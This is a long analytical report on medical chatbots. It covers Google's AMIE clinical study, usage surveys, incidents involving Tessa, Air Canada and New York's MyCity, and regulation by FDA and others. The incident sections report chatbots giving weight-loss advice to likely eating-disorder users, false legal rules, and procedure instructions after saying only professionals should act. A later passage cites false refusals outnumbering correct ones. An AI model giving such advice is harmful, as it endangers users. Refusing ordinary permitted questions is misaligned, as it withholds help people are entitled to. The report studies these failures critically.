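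The clinicians did significantly better than AMIE on practicality and cost-effectiveness. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute this to context. The clinicians could read the patient's record and AMIE's transcript, examine the patient and draw on experience of the clinic. AMIE had only the conversation, so it had to keep more possibilities open, and each extra possibility can lead to another test. A plan may therefore be safe but wasteful because a fact is missing, and a diagnostic accuracy score would not measure that waste.

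The researchers withheld AMIE's treatment plans from both patients and clinicians, so nobody acted on them. The finding that the plans were about as safe as the clinicians' is therefore based on a review of the written plans, not on patient outcomes.

The results for AMIE's questioning are more encouraging. The physicians who reviewed the conversations gave unfavourable ratings for past medical history in only two cases, for family history in four and for medication history in one. They could judge only the transcripts, so they may have missed facts that neither AMIE nor the patient mentioned. Even so, the ratings suggest that a general-purpose model with a carefully designed interview can obtain much of what patients would otherwise leave out. AMIE interviewed real patients, whereas Abbasian and colleagues tested their question-asking intermediary on simulated ones.

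### What the study can say about benefit

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those visits, they had not had time to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing in 33 cases, which is the source of the widely reported 75%, and said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. If clinicians who found AMIE useful were more likely to return the survey, these figures are too high.

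In interviews, clinicians compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking facts and discussing options. Some also found that they reviewed the same patient twice because they read the summary separately from their usual preparation. The study did not establish whether AMIE saved time overall. During the study, each conversation took up a supervising doctor's time, and many patients needed help setting up screen sharing.

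Patients' general attitudes to AI improved after they used AMIE. However, they completed the survey after also talking to the supervising doctor, so the improvement can't be attributed to AMIE alone. Fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have in an ordinary appointment. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that it doesn't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over usual care. Google announced the journal version under a more hopeful title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Clinicians and patients did describe better conversations, but nobody measured the same relationships without AMIE.

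Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers were Google employees who may own its stock. Adam Rodman, the physician who commented on the NYU comparison of clinical tools, helped lead the study and was a visiting researcher at Google for part of it. The hospital's own doctors supervised and rated the conversations, but none rated a conversation they had supervised. According to Báo Mới, Google will next run a nationwide US trial comparing visits with and without the chatbot. That trial could show whether AMIE changes anything for patients, if the researchers measure health as well as satisfaction.

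### Other places for a person

Live supervision of every conversation is expensive, and Brodeur and colleagues describe several services that use human oversight differently. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all replies from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents can transfer a patient to a nurse, but they do only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. Checking replies after they are sent costs less than live supervision, but the patient may already have acted on the advice.

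In Kenya, Penda Health's AI Consult (2025) used a general-purpose model to advise clinicians in the background. The clinician talks to the patient, examines them and decides what to do with the advice. Like MYCIN, the model depends on a trained person to put the case into medical terms. If the clinician forgets to ask about a symptom, the model may not receive that information, although a good system could prompt the clinician to ask.

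Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, which began in January 2026, automates prescription renewals for listed drugs only, with human review in stages. Renewal seems a good task for a narrow system because somebody has already decided that the patient should take the drug. The missing context is whatever has changed since then, such as a pregnancy, a new medicine or a side effect. The patient may also have stopped taking the drug without telling anyone, as in the PhysAssistBench metformin case. Limiting renewals to listed drugs doesn't catch this, and a reviewer who sees only the record can't either, so somebody has to ask the patient.

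| Arrangement | Who supplies missing context | Who can stop the system | What would change without that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | The patient, the supervisor, and the clinician at the visit | The supervisor | An error could go uncorrected until the visit, up to five days later |
| AI Consult in Kenya | The clinician | The clinician, by rejecting the advice | Patients would have to describe their own cases and judge the advice |
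| Prescription renewals in Utah | The patient, the earlier prescriber and any reviewer who asks further questions | The reviewer, while review lasts | Safety would depend on the drug list, the software's checks and the patient's answers |

Removing the clinician from AI Consult would be the largest change, because it would turn a tool for professionals into one for the public. In the randomised trial of chatbots, much of the models' apparent ability disappeared when lay people used them without supervision.

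The arithmetic from the Boston study also applies to staged review. If reviewers checked 300 renewals of one drug and found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%. Before reducing the review, those in charge would have to decide whether that rate is low enough for the drug, since a mistaken renewal of a skin cream usually matters less than one of a blood thinner.

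AMIE's internal records give reason to doubt that clinics could safely reduce supervision by calling a person only when the software is uncertain. AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis, and higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. An alarm based on that confidence would often fail to go off in the cases that most needed a doctor.

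## Usage records, surveys and incident reports

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so without a doctor watching. Researchers can read logs of these conversations or survey people about what they did afterwards. Journalists and courts investigate a few cases that went badly enough for someone to complain.

### What people type

*What's Up, Doc?* used two public collections of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. After filtering out fiction, academic work and other material, the researchers had about 11,000 health conversations containing 25,000 user messages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each message by its purpose, such as describing a symptom or asking about a treatment. When people checked the labels, they found a precision of 84%.

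The messages averaged 24 tokens, or very roughly 18 words. In 55% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so those users never supplied any details they had left out, even if the chatbot asked for them. Some of them asked questions like "What is a vasectomy?", which need no personal details. But users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation.

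*What's Up, Doc?* gives examples of details that users omitted or revealed late, but doesn't count them. Researchers could use its labels to find conversations in which a user asks for a diagnosis or treatment and adds medical history afterwards. Counting those conversations would give only a minimum, because it would miss any facts that users never disclosed.

The researchers counted leading questions about treatment, in which the user names the treatment they have in mind. "Will this drug work for my condition?" is leading, while "What would be the best drug for my condition?" is not. Leading questions made up about 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation and appeared in about 33% of conversations that included such a message.

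Many of these questions are harmless because the treatment is suitable. Two clinicians judged a sample of 75. One considered the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both did in only 18. The share of inappropriate treatments is 24% if both clinicians have to object and 48% if one objection is enough. Combined with the 23%, this suggests that roughly 5% to 11% of messages seeking a treatment recommendation steer the chatbot towards an inappropriate treatment.

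Some users asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that isn't an accepted treatment for their condition. Another wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions. *MedRedFlag* tested for the same kind of failure.

Users expressed disagreement or negative emotion in only 1.99% of conversations with the chatbot. After such a message, they typically read one more reply and left, although those who disagreed were about as likely to disagree again as to leave. A developer who relies on complaints to find errors will therefore miss most of them.

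These logs can't show how often people stray outside a system's field, because the chatbots were general-purpose and the researchers dropped any conversation in which more than half of the user's messages were not about health. People may also have held back because they knew that others could read the conversation. Some of the replies came from models that were already years old, so the researchers concentrated on what users wrote. The study is therefore much better evidence about how people ask questions than about how well current systems answer them.

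### What people say they did next

KFF, a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults for *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). In the previous year, 32% had used a chatbot for health information. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 58% of those who asked about mental health.

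These percentages are based on 407 and 234 people, with margins of error of 6 and 8 percentage points respectively (KFF, 2026). Since 29% of adults had asked about physical health, about 12% of all adults had asked and not followed up.

Not following up can be sensible. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. In KFF's survey, 16% of adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek care for a physical problem, the same task that the written triage cases test. Others had less choice. Among those who used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the latter figure was 38%.

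KFF found that 41% of people who used AI for health had given it context by uploading personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. This could help considerably, given how much test results changed ChatGPT Health's advice in the Mount Sinai study, but the other 59% relied on what they thought to type.

In a later poll by KFF (2026), conducted in May, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues made poor choices, which is a reason to doubt this confidence.

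In Britain, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults in March. It found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another National Health Service (NHS) service, and 25% had used one as well as contacting a service. Among the 866 people who had used AI for health purposes, 39% said one of their main reasons was that they were unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP, and 25% said they were waiting too long for NHS services.

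The survey's most worrying figure is that 21% of those 866 people had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot said. But 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek it. The same person could answer yes to both questions, since each asked whether something had ever happened. Most users (59%) believed that using AI in this way had been good for their physical health, while 10% believed it had been bad.

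Self-reports can't establish whether any of these people needed care. If 21 people stay at home on a chatbot's advice, the survey result is the same whether all of them have colds or 20 have colds and one has appendicitis. King's College London acknowledges that some of the conditions will have been too minor to need attention and that there is no way to know which.

Self-reports are also poor evidence of what caused a decision, because people may blame or credit the chatbot for something they would have done anyway. Without a transcript, researchers can't tell whether the chatbot was wrong or the user misread a cautious reply. Satisfaction ratings can mislead too, because someone with an undiagnosed cancer may be pleased with the chatbot's reassurance, and people who became seriously ill are less likely to answer a survey. Comparing conversations with later medical records, as in the Boston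 study of AMIE, could give better evidence, but researchers would need users' permission and a way to find people who never saw a doctor.

### Tessa and the eating disorders charity

Tessa was a rule-based chatbot for preventing eating disorders in adult women at risk of developing one (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). Its developers wrote the replies in advance.

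This original version had good evidence behind it. MDedge describes a randomised trial of 700 women in which about half used the chatbot and the rest were on a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* reports that the chatbot reduced concerns about weight and shape through six months of follow-up and may have prevented some eating disorders. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it receive nothing, but few systems in everyday use have even that much evidence.

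In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, announced that it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years, and it promoted a chatbot called Tessa as a resource. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week through a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Maxwell pointed out that most people would find this advice harmless, but that a focus on losing weight can feed an eating disorder.

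NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, had added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she says the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The charity also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the program, but Maxwell's opening question was one that a visitor to its website might ask.

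The successful trial was therefore little reassurance about the chatbot that Maxwell used, because both the program and its users had changed. The developers had designed Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder, but NEDA was now offering it to people who might already have one and who had previously been able to contact a person.

Tessa's problems extended beyond generated text. In October 2022, it advised Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders organisation, to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as a bag of chips with fruit. Michigan Public reports that Rauws called this pre-scripted language, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's original development, denied that her team had written it.

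*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes another exchange, in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article takes replies like this as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. But a program that only selects prewritten replies could make the same mistake by putting the message in the wrong category, such as one meant for users who had just listed their strengths.

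JEM, another rule-based chatbot on the same subject, has had a better reception. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* covers six months of its real use. People who answered the survey were highly satisfied, and their anxiety, depression and body image mostly improved within a session. Those who disliked JEM may have left before reaching the survey, so this is weaker evidence than Tessa's trial, though it comes from ordinary use.

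### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, and then learned from employees that the airline didn't allow claims after travel.

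The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the company could update it. Air Canada nevertheless argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

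The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated the correct rule. But a link protects only users who open it and notice the contradiction. Moffatt was booking a flight for the next day. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or the rule may be text that an employee wrote years earlier and nobody updated.

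### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Five months later, an investigation by The Markup (2024), published with the local newsroom THE CITY, found that the chatbot's answers on housing, workers' rights and running a business were often incomplete and at worst dangerously inaccurate. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists several of these answers. The chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with government housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

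Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix the problems (THE CITY, 2024). The city added a warning that visitors should not use the replies "as legal or professional advice", although the chatbot was meant to explain the law. It also improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), the city's technology chief describes moving the chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

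These measures did not solve the problem. In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business to government services in general. That December, the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and still didn't give consistently accurate answers. The agency responsible disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations for the wider MyCity programme. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had removed it by 4 February.

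Differences in local law may explain some of the errors. Shops in much of the United States can legally refuse cash, so a model trained on text from the whole country could give the usual answer instead of the one for New York. This wouldn't explain the advice about tips, because federal law bars employers from keeping them.

The auditors said the only part of MyCity that improved users' experience was an online form for childcare assistance. By June 2025 families had used it for more than 120,000 applications and renewals. But the form didn't check the child's age or the household's income against the basic eligibility rules, and 46% of applications were ineligible. The form kept the interaction under control by restricting what users could enter, but its designers still had to decide which facts it should check.

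### What incident reports leave out

An incident proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. Gizmodo reports that 2,500 people had used Tessa and notes that outsiders can't tell how many received harmful replies.

The number of reports also depends on how many people use these systems. The share of US adults who consult AI about health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF. If each user's risk had stayed the same, the number of harmful conversations would still have risen by about 70%, so a rise in incident reports doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

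Helpful conversations rarely become news, and many harmful ones also go unreported because someone first has to recognise the error. Moffatt discovered the error when the airline wouldn't pay. Maxwell knew the subject from her own illness and her work, and the journalists in New York compared the chatbot's answers with the law. A user without that knowledge might follow the same advice and never connect it with what happened later. Unless a regulator requires operators to report incidents, the public record depends heavily on unusually well-informed users.

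False refusals rarely appear in this record, probably because people who get no answer try elsewhere and seldom share screenshots of a polite refusal. Yet the smartwatch logs that Schneider and colleagues studied show that false refusals can far outnumber correct ones. New York's limits on what people could ask MyCity may also have caused some false refusals, but nobody has published a count.

### Whether other sectors fail for the same reasons

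The table sorts the cases by type of error and by how the developer made the system narrow.

| Case | Type of error | Narrow training or narrow remit |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa's cheerful reply to a distressed user | Wrong in-scope answer that missed the user's state of mind | Probably narrow training, in the form of prewritten replies |
| Tessa's weight-loss advice | Out-of-scope answer that also ignored who was likely to be asking | Probably narrow remit, after the generative upgrade |
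| Air Canada's refund rule | Wrong in-scope answer | Unknown |
| MyCity's legal advice | Wrong in-scope answers | Narrow remit |
| Instructions for a procedure on a child | An answer the chatbot should have withheld | Neither, because the chatbot was general-purpose |

The medical and non-medical cases differ in their immediate causes. In medicine, much of the difficulty comes from what patients leave out or what the system fails to infer. Tessa fits this pattern, because ordinary diet advice became dangerous when the person asking had an eating disorder. Moffatt's question, as far as the tribunal's record shows, included everything the chatbot needed. Whether a New York shop may refuse cash is also a complete question when put to a chatbot about New York's rules. Both chatbots made false statements about their own fields.

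Broader language understanding would not have prevented those errors, because GPT-4 already understood language broadly and MyCity remained unreliable after the upgrade. The city needed a complete, current statement of its own rules and a set of questions with known answers for testing the chatbot after every change. These cases show that a general-purpose model can lack knowledge of the field its developer has restricted it to.

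The organisations' mistakes look more alike across sectors. Cass changed how Tessa produced its answers, and NEDA apparently didn't know. New York expanded MyCity's scope while the chatbot was still giving unreliable answers, and in a summary the NYC Comptroller (2025) blames weak oversight and testing for problems across the whole programme. Air Canada published two incompatible versions of one rule. Each operator could have found its errors by asking its chatbot a few ordinary questions and having someone who knew the subject read the replies.

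Missing context may matter outside medicine too, even if the non-medical cases don't show it. An outsider can catch a false legal rule by comparing the reply with the law. But when a reply is wrong because the user left something out, a journalist or judge reading the transcript may have no reason to suspect an error.

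## What regulators ask for before routine use

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. For many devices, it must also provide evidence of safety before selling them. The operator of an ordinary chatbot has neither duty under device law, even if people ask it the same medical questions. The difference depends largely on the purpose each company states for its product.

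### How intended use sets the evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exceptions. The intended use covers what the product does, for which patients, and who will use it. The maker has to show that the product is safe and effective for that use. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device in the middle class can usually be cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

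This method suits a tool with fixed inputs and outputs. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible nodules on adults' chest X-rays for radiologists, and users can't ask it about other conditions. A tester can collect several hundred X-rays, have specialists agree on where the nodules are, and count how many the software misses.

Users can type anything into a chatbot, so testers have no complete list of inputs to sample from. MedTech Dive points out that open-ended inputs, multiple tasks and variable outputs make it harder to know the boundaries of a device's intended use. The maker can still write a narrow statement of purpose, but users may never read it.

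### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026, the FDA revised two non-binding guidance documents that help companies determine which health software it does not intend to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without first seeking public comment.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA corrected slightly on 29 January, explains when software that advises on care is not a device. The software has to pass four tests:

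1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

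Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third test and counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software of this kind.

These tests are hard to apply to a chatbot. For example, FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. FDA will regulate the same software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A doctor can ask a chatbot both questions within a minute, so the user, rather than the maker, decides whether the product is used in a way that FDA regulates.

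The medication-reminder assistant has a similar problem. If it tells the daughter that drowsiness is common and wears off, it is advising a caregiver. But its developer intended it only to handle tablet times, and device law starts from what the developer intended.

The guidance comes closest to a rule about implicit context in its fourth test. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the information it needs, and that the output alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This would help if the software expects a kidney result and the record has none, but not if the designer never thought to list the missing fact. Following the recommendation is also a way for software to stay exempt, and it protects clinicians, who are better placed than patients to notice a gap.

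The other document, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk versions of these products comply with device rules, including the duty to report injuries. A product isn't low risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without specific controls. None of FDA's examples of riskier products, which include sunlamps and brain stimulators, is risky because of bad advice.

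Under this guidance, helping people reach weight-loss goals is a wellness purpose, while treating an eating disorder is a medical one. Regulators who classify a product by its claims can't tell from those claims when its weight-loss advice reaches someone with an eating disorder, as Tessa's did.

The guidance might discourage a useful warning. A wellness product can suggest seeing a professional when a reading falls outside the usual range, but it cannot name a disease or recommend treatment. If a user tells a wellness chatbot that her husband's face is drooping and his speech is slurred, the chatbot should name stroke and tell her to call an ambulance. Read literally, the guidance would make that reply a reason to treat the product as a medical device. The FDA wrote the passage about products that measure the body and seems unlikely to penalise such a reply, but a cautious company might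 still prefer its chatbot to give a vaguer one.

FDA states that coverage by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. On 7 January, the day after it issued the wellness document, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### When the disclaimer and the users disagree

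OpenAI's terms describe ChatGPT Health as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", according to National Law Review's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI invites users to connect their medical records to the product, and claims that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Nguyen (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* that OpenAI might fall under FDA regulation if it had designed the product for diagnosis or treatment.

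Many users want something close to a diagnosis, such as help deciding whether to see a doctor, and a disclaimer does not change how they use the answer.

FDA has grounds to look beyond a product's disclaimer. Under its wellness guidance, it considers a product's interface and functions as well as its labelling and advertising, and under its decision-support guidance, it treats recommendations to patients as a device function. It is unclear whether FDA will apply this reasoning to general chatbots. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's latest paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices.

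For now, companies first judge for themselves whether a feature needs regulatory review. In 2024 Dexcom, a diabetes technology company, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, the company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA beforehand.

### What FDA has authorised

FDA's digital health advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. Almost a year later, FDA had published no guidance on it, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by an app maker. Moen checked FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found no generative product for a mental health condition. FDA had cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July, but the program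 doesn't hold conversations.

In June UpDoc (2026) announced what it called the first FDA clearance for medical software with a patient-facing language model. The software can adjust the insulin of a patient with type 2 diabetes within limits that a physician has approved. In the announcement, UpDoc describes a broad platform whose agents complete clinical tasks autonomously. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the clearance itself as narrow and supervised by clinicians. It dates the clearance to 23 December 2025 and summarises the design as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

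That design removes the risk that the language model will invent a dose, but the protocol still depends on the conversation for the right facts. A patient who mentions that he has been vomiting since yesterday may need a different dose or a doctor. If the protocol has no entry for vomiting, the language model has to pass the remark to someone who can respond. The clearance is therefore evidence that a conversational device can meet FDA's requirements when its task is small and a clinician sets the limits, but not that FDA would accept a chatbot that answers any medical question.

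### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Binding requirements may be a long way off. Covington notes that key guidance came only years after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

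The paper would rank each function by how strongly it directs or takes action and by how bad the consequences of a mistake could be. In FDA examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, although both functions only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. Advice to patients may also rank higher than advice to clinicians because patients can't check it, which fits the results of Bean and colleagues' trial.

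| | FDA's current approach | Ideas in the August 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated context | To stay exempt, software for clinicians should point out missing information | Test whether the device asks follow-up questions or settles on an answer too early |
| Out-of-scope requests | The maker states the intended use, users and patients | Test whether the device keeps to its scope under pressure and in long conversations, and count excessive refusal as a failure |
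| Testing with real users | Depends on the device and its risk | Choose among five methods, from a review of past cases to a prospective study |
| Monitoring after release | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Repeat the tests, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for declining performance |
| Changes to the model | A significant change may need a new submission unless FDA has approved a plan for it in advance | Repeat the original tests, including after a change by the model's supplier |

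These ideas address many of the failures that researchers have found in chatbots. They also apply to the finished product, including its prompts and filters, so a maker couldn't rely on the underlying model's exam scores. Zhou complained that regulators say what companies must demonstrate but not how to test it, and the paper partly fills that gap.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA calls this approach "competency-based" and compares it to the way doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a sample and infer how the doctor would treat the rest. This inference is less reliable for a language model. ChatGPT Health, for example, consistently recognised strokes and meningitis but often rated an asthma attack as less urgent than it was. A doctor who recognised those two conditions so consistently would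 probably recognise the asthma attack too.

One of the five methods uses trained actors as patients. Actors can test whether a system asks good questions, but those who know their symptoms well may answer more clearly than sick people do. The maker of a product for the public would also need to test it with people who don't know which facts matter.

### Less proof before release, more checking afterwards

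The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. Despite Innolitics's commercial interest, its point about versions is sound, because a supplier can change a model after the study ends.

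The fewer conversations people review, the more users may receive dangerous advice before reviewers notice. Suppose a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month, gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000, and has clinicians read a random 500 each month. The chance that they see no dangerous advice in the first month is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. They would need six months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and by then about 600 users would have received dangerous advice. Reviewers would find cases sooner if software could recognise suspicious conversations and select them for review.

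Reviewers can't find a fact that the patient never typed. To catch errors caused by missing facts, the maker would have to contact some users later or compare conversations with medical records. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association wants the FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms. That change would help only when somebody connects an injury with a chatbot's advice.

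The FDA may already be relaxing its expectation that medical AI be proven safe before release. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site STAT, describes a federal pilot under which medical AI can reach patients first and be proven safe later. This account is second-hand, and the pilot's significance depends on its safeguards.

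A supplier may also update a model without the device maker knowing. FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. It also suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily file a confidential description of the model with FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

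### Europe, Britain and the US states

European device law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. If a company sells a symptom checker for adults and parents will obviously use it for their children, the company must consider that risk. The same duty could cover predictable omissions and stray questions, although the regulation has no specific test for either. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs review by an independent body before sale. Makers must also support their claims with clinical evidence, keep collecting it after release, report serious incidents and tell the reviewing body about substantial changes.

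The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for certain listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, device law provides most of the protection. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose falls largely outside both device law and the high-risk duties, though the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

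Britain still uses rules based on older European law, under which much medical software falls into the lowest risk class and needs no outside review. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model a developer adapts for medicine probably is one. The government set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

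US states have mostly regulated what a chatbot may offer or call itself. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and lets therapists use AI only in supporting roles. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician. These laws can prevent deception, but participants in Bean and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to software and still chose the wrong care.

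Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to requiring evidence. It gives companies a legal defence if they follow a written policy that covers, among other things, testing before and after release and what happens when a user is at risk of harm. This encourages testing but doesn't set a score that the chatbot must reach. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but this requirement doesn't cover ordinary medical emergencies.

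### Strict rules and loose ones

Strict rules for medical chatbots could push people towards products that have met no medical standard. UpDoc's software is available through health systems, so it is little help to people who turn to AI because they have no regular provider or can't get an appointment. If a company has to spend years testing a depression chatbot, people with depression can talk to a general-purpose one for free in the meantime. Delay is not automatically safe, and a regulator should compare a new product with what its users would otherwise do.

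Loose rules reward companies for claiming little about their products. Suppose two companies build similar chatbots on the same model. One tests its chatbot on people with depression and advertises the results, so its chatbot counts as a medical device. The other advertises "emotional wellness", adds a disclaimer and attracts many of the same users. The second company has less to prove, even though its users may be at greater risk because nobody has tested the product on them.

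A regulator could narrow this difference by judging general chatbots on what they tell people to do, as FDA proposes for products that already count as devices. Full device review of every general chatbot would be hard, since one model may answer questions about rashes, recipes and tax. Regulators might instead cover the most dangerous uses with lighter duties, for example by requiring operators with many health users to publish triage test results after each model change and report serious injuries they learn of.

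Someone also has to be responsible when a supervised system goes wrong. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other providers have urged the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinic can't inspect. But a clinic creates a risk that the developer may be unable to see if it offers an adult symptom checker to children or stops reading the system's alerts.
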